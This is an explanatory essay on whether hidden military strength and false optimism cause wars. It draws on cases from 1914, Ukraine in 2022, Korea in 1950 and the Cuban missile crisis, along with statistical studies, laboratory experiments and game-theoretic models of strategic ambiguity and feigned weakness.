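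### The great powers in July 1914

Hidden capabilities seem to have mattered less in 1914. Van Evera reports that the German general staff expected to crush France in four weeks and its allies within four months. Russians talked of winning in two or three months, and a British officer thought Germany would be "easy prey" for Britain and France.

A secret weapon on one side would explain the other side's overconfidence, but not why both alliances expected a quick victory. Both overrated what attacking armies could achieve, in a kind of warfare that every general staff could study. Van Evera calls this belief in attack the cult of the offensive. Nationalism added to the overconfidence. Blainey quotes the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitting that many Germans had given in to the temptation to overestimate their country's forces.

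The governments were also uncertain about each other's intentions. German planners hoped that Britain would not send troops to France immediately and that Belgium would offer only token resistance. They mainly misjudged resolve. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, argues that mutual optimism can be a rational explanation for war once we recognise how hard it is to infer an enemy's motives. For example, a state may stand firm because it is strong or because it thinks its enemy has already chosen war. If its rival cannot tell which, the rival has less reason to lower its estimate of its own relative strength.

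The outbreak of the First World War is therefore good evidence for Blainey's general thesis, but weak evidence that secret capabilities cause wars.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

In February 2022, most analysts expected Russia to win quickly. Debs notes that Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities by a widely used index. But the attack on Kyiv failed, and the war was still going on two years later.

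Vladimir Putin spoke of his country's "invincible force", so overconfidence may well have contributed. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Western analysts, who had no reason to flatter the Russian army, made much the same forecast. Bad analysis of public information is the more likely common cause. The index uses public figures such as population, steel production and military spending, which are a poor guide to how well an army will fight or how hard a country will resist.

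Ukrainians knew their own determination better than outsiders did, so some of what the analysts missed was private information in a loose sense. But Ukrainians were not hiding it. Volodymyr Zelensky called his people "indomitable", which was true, but any leader in his position would have said the same. Concealed capabilities therefore played at most a small part in the general misjudgement. Because Ukraine is not a great power, the case is more useful for showing where false optimism comes from than for estimating how often it leads great powers to fight each other.

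### Why a list of wars cannot prove the thesis

Van Evera collected striking boasts in his survey of thirty wars. But we cannot tell whether false optimism makes war more likely without also knowing how common it is in crises that end peacefully.

Studying only wars cannot show how much false optimism raises the risk of war, because that also depends on how common false optimism is in crises that end peacefully. Suppose 30 of 100 crises led to war, and at least one side was too optimistic before each of the 30 wars. If false optimism was also present in 63 of the 70 peaceful crises, then 30 of the 93 crises with false optimism led to war. That is 32%, barely more than the 30% for all crises. If it was present in only 7 of the peaceful crises, the figure is 30 out of 37, or 81%.

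Van Evera rejects the rule that researchers must study peace as well as war, and says he has never found it useful. But he argues from his general reading of history that states in peacetime more often overestimate their opponents, as when Americans feared in the 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. This makes his thesis more plausible, though he acknowledges that he did not measure peacetime optimism systematically. The best comparison would be with tense crises that ended peacefully, since governments may behave differently when war is a remote possibility.

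Hindsight is another problem, because most wars have a loser, and historians who know the result can usually find someone in the losing government who predicted victory. Some of those predictions were not honest estimates. When the German emperor told departing troops in August 1914 that they would be home before the leaves fell, he had an obvious reason to sound confident. "At least some" false optimism is also easy to find in a large government, where officials often disagree.

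Blainey dismissed miscalculation as "a description masquerading as an explanation", because at least one side misjudges its bargaining power before every war. His own thesis is open to a similar complaint unless researchers can measure the two sides' disagreement about relative strength before the fighting starts. To study secret capabilities, they also need to separate real hidden strength from overconfidence. One way to do both is to use secret alliances as a measure of hidden strength, as Bas and Schub do in work summarized by Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*.

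## Statistical and experimental tests of hidden strength as a cause of conflict

Researchers rarely know enough about military secrets to test their effects. Nobody has a list of every state's hidden weapons by year, and weapons that were never revealed are missing from the data. A test also needs evidence of what the rival believed before any fighting began, because inferring false optimism from the war it is meant to explain would be circular.

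*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke 2021) describes another obstacle. When one state gains a visible advantage, its rival expects to do worse in a war and usually concedes more, so even a very important weapon may change the terms of deals without changing the number of wars. A hidden advantage should have a clearer effect on the record of conflicts, because the rival doesn't know to concede, but researchers first have to find a kind they can measure.

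### Secret alliances from 1816 to 1923

*Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (Bas and Schub 2016) uses secret alliances, many of which historians have since catalogued, to measure hidden strength. An ally's promise to fight makes a state stronger, and a rival that does not know about the promise will underestimate that state. The study covers 24,886 dyad-years (one pair of states in one year) between 1816 and 1923.

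One statistical study measures strength with an index of national capabilities and estimates each state's view of its own chances separately. In a pair of states, A and B, A adds its own score to those of its public and secret allies, leaving out any that are also allied with B. It compares this total with the scores of B and B's public allies, plus a guess at how much secret help B has. B makes the same calculation about A.

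A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a secret ally creates mutual optimism. Suppose A and B each score 10, and each guesses that the other has secret help worth 2. If neither has any, each puts its chance of winning at 10/(10 + 12), or 45.5%. The two estimates add up to 91%, so both states are too pessimistic. If A has a secret ally worth 5, its estimate rises to 15/(15 + 12), or 55.6%, while B's stays at 45.5%, and the total rises to 101%. An ally worth 3 would have left the total below 100%, even though B had allowed for only 2, because A was also allowing for secret help that B did not have.

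When secret allies were stronger than expected, the chance that a pair of states would begin a militarized dispute in a given year rose by about 60%, from 2.7% to 4.3%. The 90% interval for this increase of 1.6 percentage points runs from 0.8 to 2.5. The analysis accounted for the two states' relative power, distance from each other, types of government and existing alliances.

Bas and Schub also used the sum of the two estimates as a continuous measure. Raising it from 0.8 to 1.3 increased the yearly chance of a dispute only from 2.6% to 3.1%, and in the supplementary tests one continuous version of the analysis was no longer statistically significant. This is a weakness, because a larger disagreement should be more dangerous than a small one. But the bargaining model does not predict a steady rise. In the model, optimism rules out every deal only above a threshold, and a continuous measure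 can blur that sudden change.

A more serious problem is that states may sign secret alliances because they already mean to attack. In April 1866, Prussia and Italy signed a secret treaty that would lapse unless Prussia went to war within three months. Both were at war with Austria by the end of June. Such a case would add to the correlation even if Austria's ignorance of the treaty had made no difference. Bas and Schub ran checks for this possibility, but plans to attack are also secret, so no check can rule it out completely.

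States have other reasons to keep alliances secret. Kuo (2020), in *Secrecy among Friends*, argues that secret partners press a state not to sign public pacts with others later. The more secret partners a state has, the stronger its reasons to hide its next alliance. Some treaties may therefore have been secret because of commitments to earlier partners rather than a planned war. This weakens the objection, although it does not explain why the states wanted the alliances in the first place.

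Chicago Policy Review notes that the data set also leaves out alliances that remain unknown and public alliances with secret clauses, so the true effect could be larger than the estimate.

### The Bosnian crisis of 1908

Bas and Schub illustrate their argument with the crisis over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1908. Serbia wanted the territory and expected Russian support against Austria-Hungary. In Bas and Schub's account, Serbia did not know about Austria-Hungary's secret alliance with Germany, and the two sides' different expectations of what Germany would do worsened the crisis. In March 1909 Germany pressed Russia to accept the annexation. Russia gave way, Serbia then backed down, and there was no war.

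The outcome fits the theory, since the weaker side conceded once it was clear that Germany would support its ally. But the alliance was no longer secret. Bismarck had shown the treaty to the Russian ambassador in 1887, as Lindsey recounts, and the two allies published it in 1888. Serbia and Russia could not know in 1908 whether Germany would risk a war over a Balkan annexation, so the crisis is better evidence about hidden resolve than about hidden strength.

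### Shifting power and hidden costs in the laboratory

Every real crisis involves some private information, so historians cannot compare crises with and without it. The political scientist Kai Quek avoided this problem by having volunteers bargain for money under conditions he controlled.

Two players, A and B, had to divide 10 points. If they fought, each lost 2 points. In the first stage they were equally strong, so fighting left each with 5 − 2 = 3. In the second stage A was stronger, so fighting left A with 5 and B with 1. A made a demand in the first stage. In some games the computer locked in that demand, and in others A could change it in the second stage.

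In Quek's games, if player A's demand was binding, A could offer player B 4 points and both would do better than by fighting. If A could change its demand, the players faced a commitment problem, because A might promise B 4 points and later leave B with 1 or 2. B therefore did better to fight immediately for 3. Quek also tested private information by hiding the opponent's cost of war from players in some of the games.

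Each group played under one rule, then switched to the other. The table gives the share of games that ended in war just before and just after the switch.

| Costs of war | Order of the rules | War when A's demand was binding | War when A could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Binding first | 33% | 67% |
| Known | Changeable first | 11% | 56% |
| Hidden | Binding first | 11% | 67% |
| Hidden | Changeable first | 43% | 71% |

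On a simple average of these figures, letting A change its demand raised the share of wars by about 40 percentage points, compared with only 5 to 8 points for hiding the costs. The effect of hiding costs could easily be chance, because about 35 pairs of players were divided among four groups and one extra war could change a group's figure by 11 points or more.

The effect of shifting power appeared again in rounds 11 to 15, when B could fight without waiting to hear A's demand. Quek's regression results imply that about 73% of games ended in war when A could change its demand, compared with 8% when it could not.

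These experiments are strong evidence that people will fight to avoid a worse bargain later, but much weaker evidence that secret weapons are harmless, because the hidden information was about the costs of war. Fey and Ramsay found that uncertainty about costs is easier to settle peacefully than uncertainty about strength. A fairer test of a secret weapon would hide one side's chance of winning from the other.

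Laboratory players also fight when the theory predicts they won't. Most of the wars in Quek's first three rounds under binding demands happened after A offered B exactly 3 points. B could get the same by fighting, so it lost nothing by refusing an offer it may have found insulting. In another experiment, about a quarter of the interactions ended in conflict even though players knew each side's chance of winning. Comparing two versions of a game is therefore more informative than counting the wars in either one.

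In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran a similar two-stage game. In each stage, the rising side made an offer and the declining side accepted it or fought. Preventive wars were less common when the shift in power was smaller, so the size of an expected shift seems to matter as well as its existence.

### Japan's decision for war in 1941

To see whether leaders reason in the same way, Quek read the records of the meetings between July and December 1941 at which Japan's government decided to attack the United States. The United States imposed a full oil embargo on Japan in August, so Quek could compare the records from before and after it.

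In July, Japan's leaders were mainly concerned with the war in China, expansion in Asia and a possible war with the Soviet Union. They accepted that their plans might lead to war with Britain and the United States, but they heard no specific plan to attack the Americans. By September the argument had changed. The navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, warned that Japan was losing vital materials while its enemies grew stronger. Briefing papers for the September conference predicted that any concession would lead the United States to demand more. In November the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, said that Japan would have no oil for its armed forces in two years.

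Japan's leaders knew how much oil they had, and they expected American naval and air forces to grow quickly. Nobody in these passages was worried about a hidden American weapon. The case shows that a visible shift in power can push a government towards war without any secret. But Quek chose it for its sharp shift in power and set out only to examine the commitment problem, so it cannot show that private information is unimportant in general.

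The records also suggested that the speed of the decline mattered. Japan's leaders set a deadline for war, and in November the foreign minister complained that the shortage of time left him hardly any room to negotiate. Quek tested this with another experiment, in which A became stronger after either 30 or 60 seconds. War ended 88% of the games with the shorter deadline and 56% of those with the longer one. But the difference was not statistically significant when he replaced one session's first-round results with those from its second or third round, and he treats the finding as preliminary. If the effect is real, a rival that suddenly discovers a secret programme may be more dangerous than one that has watched the same programme grow for years.

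### Reconnaissance satellites

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor depended on surprise. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke argue that an attacker could not easily rely on surprise today, because reconnaissance satellites make large military preparations hard to hide. If hidden preparations make war more likely, states that can detect them should fight less.

Early and Gartzke tested this using data on serious militarized disputes, those with many casualties, between 1950 and 2010. Pairs of states were significantly less likely to have such a dispute when either the possible attacker or the possible target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was strongest when both had them. The result held after controlling for the states' power, distance from each other, alliances and any ongoing rivalry.

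States that owned satellites were less likely to attack others, which would not be expected if satellites only warned defenders. One possible explanation is that a state with a better view of its target makes fewer mistakes about the target's strength. Another is that the first states to own satellites were rich and powerful and had other reasons to avoid major wars with one another, which statistical controls may not fully capture.

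Unlike most spying, satellites also keep working when the target knows about them. In the Lowy Institute article, Early and Gartzke contrast them with a spy who finds a flaw in an enemy's defences. If the spy's government reveals the flaw to win a concession, the enemy will repair it, so the government is tempted to save it for an attack. An advantage that the enemy knows about but cannot easily remove is more useful in negotiations.

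Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was an early test of the argument. Shortly before it, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that Russia could no longer surprise Ukraine, and that Putin might hesitate at the size of the invasion he would need without surprise. Russia invaded anyway, in full view of commercial and military satellites. One war does not refute a finding about averages, and they had warned that exposure does not always stop an aggressor. But satellites reveal little about some of the most important factors, such as how well an army will fight, and even less about a software exploit or a broken cipher.

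### Power parity and uncertainty about who would win

Other researchers have looked for situations in which uncertainty should be high. In *Information, Power, and War*, Reed (2003) argues that private information matters most near power parity, when two states are about equally strong, and finds that militarized conflict was more likely there. This is plausible because a hidden weapon might decide a war between equals but would seldom change who wins if one state were ten times as strong as the other.

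But researchers calculate parity from public figures, so it doesn't measure what either state is hiding. Two equal states may know each other's forces well, and a much weaker state may have a secret capability that nobody suspects. Parity also tends to occur when a rising state is catching up with a dominant one, which is when a commitment problem is likely. Reed's result could therefore reflect the dominant state's fear of decline as much as hidden strength.

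One newer statistical analysis rejects relative power as a stand-in for uncertainty. It instead measured how uncertain the outcome of a war would be, and found that states were more cautious when that uncertainty was greater. This finding can be consistent with the evidence from secret alliances, although the two appear to conflict. A state whose rival has a secret ally may feel quite certain about the outcome and be wrong, whereas a state that knows it cannot predict a war may make a generous offer, as B does in the bargaining model once it thinks A is probably strong.

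*The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, according to its replication record, traces uncertainty about a state's military power both to that state and to its strategic surroundings. *Uncertainty and International Conflict* proposes a way to separate information problems from commitment problems by treating the start of a conflict as the result of two processes, although the data show only whether a conflict began, not which process caused it. This could help with cases like Reed's, but the answer depends heavily on which variables the researcher assigns to each process.

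*The Logic of Secret Alliances* (Smith and Bils, 2026) presents a model in which the possibility of secret alliances can weaken the deterrent effect of public ones, even if no secret alliances exist. States may also hide an alliance to avoid provoking a shared enemy, in which case publishing it would carry a risk too. A comparison of pairs of states with and without secret allies would miss any effect that the possibility of secrecy has on both groups. Smith and Bils do not test their theory, so the size of that effect remains unknown.

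### How much hidden strength adds to the risk

In both the secret-alliance and satellite studies, states had more disputes when they could hide their strength. The alliance study gives the more useful estimate of the effect's size because it measures something that one side did not know. If the yearly risks of 2.7% and 4.3% stayed constant, the chance of at least one dispute in ten years would rise from about 24% to 36%.

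That is a substantial increase in disputes, but the effect on war is much less certain. Militarized disputes include threats and shows of force, and most never become wars. If one dispute in twenty did, with or without a secret ally, the yearly chance of war between two states would rise from about 0.14% to 0.22%, or less than one additional war per thousand pairs of states each year. The increase would be larger if hidden strength also made disputes more likely to escalate, but Bas and Schub's main estimate covers only the start of disputes.

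The figures on alliances may also be a poor guide to secret weapons. A powerful ally can add more to a state's strength than almost any single weapon, so weapons would have a smaller effect. But states can reveal an alliance more safely than a secret weapon, so they have more reason to stay silent about the weapon until the fighting starts. And all the data on alliances come from before nuclear weapons, which have made great-power war so destructive that a rival may offer generous terms even when it has little suspicion of hidden strength.

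## Why deterrence needs disclosure, and what ambiguity can do instead

A state is deterred when it decides against starting a dispute because it expects to lose too much. That expectation depends on how strong it believes its opponent to be, so a weapon it has never heard of cannot deter it, however much damage the weapon would do.

Suppose A holds 0.75 of the disputed prize and B, which holds the other 0.25, is thinking of attacking. If B wins, it gains A's 0.75. If it loses, it forfeits its own 0.25. War costs it 0.1 either way. With w as B's own estimate of its chance of winning, B attacks if its expected gain is larger than its expected loss:

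w × 0.75 > (1 − w) × 0.25 + 0.1.

Suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.8. The weapon doesn't deter B, because B doesn't know about it. B puts its own chance of winning, w, at 0.5, so it expects to gain 0.375 and lose 0.225, and it attacks. Had B known that w was really 0.2, it would have expected to gain 0.15 and lose 0.3, and would not have attacked. On average, the war leaves B with 0.1 instead of 0.25 and A with 0.7 instead of 0.75.

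B can be deterred without being certain that A has the weapon. If B assigns probability q to A having it, B estimates its own chance of winning at 0.5 − 0.3q. Attacking is no longer worthwhile once q is above 0.5, so B leaves A alone whether or not the weapon exists.

### The Doomsday Machine

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has secretly built a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The Soviet ambassador reveals the machine only after a rogue American general has ordered an attack. Another general, Buck Turgidson, dismisses the claim as "an obvious commie trick". Dr. Strangelove asks why the Soviets did not tell the world, since the machine is pointless if nobody knows about it.

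Green and Long use the film to explain why clandestine capabilities are hard to use for deterrence. They point out that the fictional machine did not need secrecy to work, so the Soviets could have announced it earlier without losing anything.

Turgidson's disbelief is a separate problem. Even without a machine, the Soviet Union would have had reason to claim one once the bombers were on their way, just as a weak A has reason to call itself strong. An announcement is more useful before a crisis, when the other side has time to check it.

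A state with a clandestine capability is in a harder position, because letting the enemy verify that the capability exists could also show the enemy which weakness to fix. Whether a government takes that risk depends partly on how easily the enemy could find a countermeasure.

### Tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba that could reach American cities, but it missed 98 smaller, tactical nuclear warheads that Soviet troops could have used against an invasion. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute at George Washington University, lists 80 warheads for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. American analysts mistook the cruise missiles for a conventional coastal-defence weapon. They spotted the Lunas on 25 October and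 knew they could carry nuclear warheads, but invasion planners discounted the possibility that the warheads were on the island.

On 27 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, recommended air strikes and an invasion of Cuba. On 2 November their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, told President Kennedy to expect about 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days of an invasion if nobody used nuclear weapons, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Taylor had no experience on which to base a figure if nuclear weapons were used, but he expected very heavy losses at the outset.

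Taylor and John McCone, the director of the CIA, thought that the Lunas might have nuclear warheads. But Taylor still called the invasion plans "adequate and feasible", assuming the fighting stayed conventional. American intelligence never identified the much larger force of nuclear cruise missiles, some of which were 15 miles from the American base at Guantánamo Bay.

The true expected loss also depended on whether Soviet commanders would have fired their tactical nuclear weapons. They could physically do so without codes from Moscow. A draft order would have let them fire if the Americans attacked and they could not contact Moscow. The Soviet defence minister never signed it, though Soviet veterans later said he had given the permission orally. On 27 October Moscow forbade any use without its order. The National Security Archive still concludes that Soviet troops would in all likelihood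 have used nuclear weapons against an American landing. Even if the chance was much lower, 18,500 was a serious underestimate of the expected casualties.

Kennedy held off invading because he wanted a diplomatic settlement and the missiles he knew about were reason enough to fear a war. The hidden warheads were not what stopped him. American ships might have been more cautious had they known that one Soviet submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October they used practice depth charges against it, and by the National Security Archive's account, the captain thought he was under attack and came very close to firing the torpedo.

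Secrecy did give the Soviet Union a diplomatic advantage. The agreement that ended the most dangerous part of the crisis did not mention the tactical weapons, so Soviet leaders at first planned to leave them in Cuba. Fidel Castro begged to keep them, arguing that the Americans did not know about them and that Cuba could hide them in caves. The Soviet envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, refused because he had come to think it too risky to give nuclear weapons to an ally that Moscow could not control. The hidden warheads would not have made an invasion less likely, because the Americans would not have known about them, but they would have made one far bloodier.

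Disclosing the tactical warheads during the crisis would also have been risky. The Americans might have decided against invading, or they might have demanded that the Soviets remove these weapons too and attacked if Moscow refused. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012) suggests only that proof of dozens of tactical warheads might have complicated the outcome.

### The Gilpatric speech

A year before the crisis, the United States had tried to deter the Soviet Union by disclosing its strength. Since the late 1950s, many Americans had believed in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union. In the JFK Library panel *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled a 1957 estimate that the Soviets would have around 200 intercontinental missiles by 1961, when they actually had four. The historian Tim Naftali said on the same panel that the Soviet leader,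 Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake. He wanted to spend less on the military and feared that the United States would take advantage if it knew how weak he was.

Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defense, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 the new administration had found that the gap was in America's favour. On 21 October he described American strength in a speech to business leaders in Virginia. The excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength* mention 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. Gilpatric also said that after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could still strike back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. This claim mattered most for deterrence, because the size of the American force would have deterred an attacker much less if a surprise attack could destroy most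 of it on the ground.

Khrushchev already knew he was behind, but he learned from the speech that the Americans knew it too and that his bluff had failed. Norris quotes a Soviet general, Anatoly Gribkov, who said that Khrushchev knew American strategic nuclear forces outnumbered his own by about 17 to 1 in 1962.

In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric said the speech was meant to convince the Soviet Union that the administration was ready for any threat to Berlin, and to persuade European allies to strengthen their conventional forces. Asked how important the speech had been, he mentioned only that it had made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier.

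Naftali argues that the speech made Khrushchev more aggressive. Khrushchev told his colleagues that war was now possible and that the Americans would adopt the Soviet tactic of using military strength to frighten the other side. He then put pressure on the United States around the world instead of waiting for his missile programme to develop, and Naftali believes the Cuban missile crisis was the result. Naftali finds it odd that nobody in the administration suggested telling Khrushchev privately, since the Kennedy brothers had a back channel to him. A private message would have avoided a public challenge, but it would not have reassured the allies.

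The timing fits Naftali's argument, since Soviet leaders received the plan for Cuba in May 1962, seven months after the speech. But Khrushchev would have had a military reason to send missiles there even without the speech. American defence intelligence estimated that they increased the explosive power the Soviets could deliver against targets in the United States by about 50%. He also wanted to protect Cuba and keep it on his side. Leaving the missile gap myth alone would also have carried risks. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the myth increased tension while it lasted and contributed to the deployment of American missiles in Europe.

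The speech probably helped push Khrushchev towards Cuba, because he could no longer use bluff as a cheap substitute for real missiles. It may also have helped deter an attack on Berlin. A disclosure can make a rival less willing to start a war and more eager to improve its position by other means.

### How much secrecy deterrence can survive

An attacker can also know too much about a defence. Before 1940 Germany knew where France's main border fortifications, the Maginot Line, ended and planned to go around them through Belgium. One comparison of seven cases, most involving nuclear weapons, rates how secret each capability was and how well it deterred an attack.

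| Capability | Secrecy | Deterrent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Maginot Line, 1940 | Very low | Low |
| Iraqi air defences, 1991 | Low | Low |
| North Korean nuclear weapons | Moderate | High |
| Pakistan's Nasr short-range nuclear missile | Moderate | High |
| Soviet medium-range missiles in Cuba, 1962 | High | Low |
| Nuclear torpedo on the Soviet submarine, 1962 | Very high | None |
| Israeli nuclear weapons, 1973 | Very high | None |

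The two successful cases, North Korea and Pakistan, combine disclosure with secrecy. Both have tested their missiles in public but conceal how many they have and where they keep them. An enemy therefore knows that an attack could be disastrous but does not know what it would have to destroy to prevent retaliation.

Seven chosen cases are weak evidence for a general rule. Both highly visible failures involved conventional defences and both successes involved nuclear weapons, so the type of weapon may matter more than the level of secrecy. The 1973 case is also hard to classify. Israel had not acknowledged its nuclear weapons, but outsiders suspected it had them, so the Arab attack may show the limits of ambiguity rather than of complete secrecy. Egypt and Syria may also have thought Israel would not use nuclear weapons in a war over limited territory.

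### Deterrence by doubt

In the example at the start, B left A alone once it thought A was more likely than not to have the weapon, even if A was actually weak. A weak state may be able to create that doubt deliberately. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008) models a big power that may attack a small one. The small power first decides whether to pay for a weapons programme. The programme may fail, and only the small power sees the result. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

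Some leaders of the big power are doves, who would never attack, and some are hawks, who would attack even an armed opponent. The rest are opportunists, who would attack an opponent they knew to be unarmed but not one they knew to be armed. When they are unsure, they have to weigh the odds. Suppose an attack is worth 2 to one opportunist and 6 to another, and that either would lose an additional 8 if the small power turned out to be armed. If the chance of that is 50%, the expected loss is 4, so the first is deterred and the second attacks.

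With inspections, both opportunists would attack an unarmed state but not an armed one. Doubt therefore protects an unarmed state from the first opportunist but exposes an armed state to the second, who would not have attacked if he had seen the weapons. Baliga and Sjöström call such attacks mistakes. Whether ambiguity helps the small power overall depends on how common each kind of opportunist is.

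Admitting the inspectors could help an armed state avoid these mistakes, but it could also provoke an attack. In the model, a few leaders of small powers are "crazy" types who might share their weapons with terrorists. Inspectors cannot tell who they are, so revealing a weapon may make a normal leader look dangerous. A North Korean official gave visiting American scientists a similar reason for ambiguity. He said a report that his country had nuclear weapons might lead the United States to act against it.

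Ambiguity also affects whether the small power builds weapons at all. If its rivals can always see whether it is armed, every leader except a dove will attack it when it is unarmed, so in the cases Baliga and Sjöström concentrate on, it always tries to arm. Ambiguity gives it some protection even if it is unarmed, so it will sometimes go without weapons if they are expensive enough. The risk of proliferation can then fall so far that every type of big-power leader is better off not knowing whether the small power is armed.

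This result holds only when the cost of weapons is in a middle range. If they are so expensive that the small power would not build them even under inspection, the big power has nothing to gain from ambiguity. If they are very cheap, the small power will probably try to build them anyway, and at least some opportunists would rather know whether it has succeeded. In the model, demanding inspections makes the small power more likely to arm, because an unarmed state can no longer hide its weakness.

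Khrushchev's bluff about his missiles worked in a similar way, although the Soviet Union was hardly a small power. For a few years, doubt about his arsenal took the place of missiles he did not have. After Gilpatric exposed the bluff, Khrushchev sent real missiles to Cuba. The bluff also had a drawback that the model leaves out, because in the model the big power does not respond by building more weapons. Naftali points out that by bluffing, Khrushchev encouraged the Americans to make the strategic balance worse for him.

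Ambiguity deters only a rival that already suspects a hidden capability. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, it works because the small power arms some of the time and the big power knows this. If the big power were sure that the small one never armed, refusing inspections would not deter an opportunist. Likewise, in the first example, B leaves A alone if q is 0.6, but if q is 0.05, B puts its chance of winning at 0.485 and attacks, even if A has the weapon.

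A state can therefore gain by staying silent about an advantage its rival suspects, though suspicion can also give the rival a reason to attack, as happened to Iraq in 2003. Staying silent about an advantage the rival doesn't suspect deters nobody. In Cuba, Taylor already thought the Lunas might have nuclear warheads, so a hint from Moscow might have been enough to make an invasion look too dangerous. Silence could not create the same doubt about the cruise missiles, because the Americans thought they already knew what those were.

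## Why a stronger state may hide its strength in a crisis

Some states go to great trouble to look weaker than they are, because a rival that sees their strength and still refuses to give way goes into the war better prepared. But a state that hides its strength cannot deter anyone with it, and it usually gets worse terms than its strength would justify.

### China's hidden army in Korea

In late September 1950, the American-led United Nations force in Korea had routed the North Korean army, and the United States had to decide whether to cross the 38th parallel and unify the country. China threatened to intervene. Washington discounted the threat, partly because MacArthur held it in contempt and partly because, according to Slantchev, the Americans did not see the preparations they expected. China had not readied Beijing for air raids, mobilised its economy or sent large forces across the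 Yalu, the river on its border with North Korea. It had also missed the best military moment to intervene, just after the American landing at Inchon, and had softened its demand, indicating that South Korean troops could cross the parallel if American troops did not.

By late November, China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, but American commanders still thought that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 UN troops. The Chinese soldiers had marched along mountain roads, hiding every man and animal by day. Any unit that had to move in daylight stood still when aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who disobeyed. On 24 November MacArthur began an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas, and a mass Chinese counter-attack shattered it.

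The strategist Thomas Schelling found it hard to explain why China entered the Korean War in secret. He thought that if the Chinese had entered openly and early, the UN force might have been content with the territory it already held. They instead chose a surprise attack "with stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence".

Slantchev points out that China had good reason to hide its troops, because American aircraft could have destroyed its columns before they reached the front. MacArthur had promised President Truman "the greatest slaughter" if the Chinese came in. An open deployment might have stopped the American advance, but China might also have lost much of its army. Some historians believe instead that China wanted the war, which would explain its secrecy. Others think its threats were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them. Slantchev rejects both views, though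 he concedes that war may have been unavoidable by November.

### Making the weak side's demand

*Feigning Weakness* models this dilemma. A knows whether it is strong or weak, but B does not. A demands a share of the prize, and B accepts or refuses. Refusal means war, but B first decides whether to pay for extra forces. B makes this decision after hearing the demand, so a large demand can serve as a warning to prepare.

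Suppose war costs each side 0.1, extra forces cost B another 0.1, and A's chances of winning are as follows.

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| Strong A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Weak A | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Arming lowers a strong A's chance of winning by 0.2 but a weak A's by only 0.05, so it is worth the expense only against a strong A. If B thinks A is strong with probability q, arming raises B's chance of winning by

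0.2q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.15q,

which is more than the cost of 0.1 when q is above one third.

B's beliefs also determine how much it will concede. If B were sure that A was weak, it would expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war and would concede at most 0.5. If B were sure that A was strong, it would arm, expect 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from war, and concede at most 0.8. When q is exactly one third, B will concede about 0.63.

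Suppose B initially thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak. In what Slantchev calls a feint equilibrium, a weak A always demands 0.63, while a strong A demands 0.8 half the time and 0.63 the other half. When A demands 0.63, the chance that it is strong is therefore one in three, which is just low enough that B accepts without arming. When A demands 0.8, B arms and fights about 56% of the time. A strong A that demands 0.8 then averages 0.44 × 0.8 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.63, the same as it gets by feigning weakness. A weak A that bluffed by demanding 0.8 would average only 0.49.

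The feint causes no wars in this example, because B always accepts the smaller demand. War occurs in about 14% of all cases, always after a strong state makes a demand that reflects its full strength. Weak states gain from the feint too, because B would concede only 0.5 to a state it knew to be weak.

The feint becomes dangerous when each side would lose little by fighting. If fighting cut each side's payoff by only 0.02, the demand a weak A would make would fall to about 0.55, but a strong A could expect 0.58 from fighting even an armed B. A strong A would therefore make the smaller demand only if B were at least 12% likely to refuse it and go to war unprepared. Slantchev describes this as luring the rival into war. The result does not hold in a second version of his model, where both sides choose how much effort to put into the fighting. States in that version still feign weakness, but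 not to provoke a refusal. He suspects that this is because of the particular formula he used to turn effort into a chance of victory.

The model implies that a strong state hides its strength less often when surprise is worth more. If a strong A's chance of beating an unarmed B rose from 0.8 to 0.9, B would arm as soon as it thought A was more than 20% likely to be strong. A strong A could then feign weakness only a quarter of the time, because doing so more often would lead B to arm even after a smaller demand. A strong A would feign weakness more often if arming were more expensive for B. At a cost of 0.12 instead of 0.1, it would do so about 88% of the time.

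B's initial suspicion also matters. If B initially thought the chance that A was strong was below one third, a strong A could always make the same demand as a weak A without prompting B to arm. A state can therefore hide its strength from an unsuspecting rival by behaving as the rival expects.

### When the strong side could simply prove it

In this model, a strong A can prove its strength only by making a demand that B often refuses. Lindsey objects that the result depends on this assumption. If A could show B its forces without losing anything by it, B would certainly concede 0.8, and no strong A would settle for 0.63.

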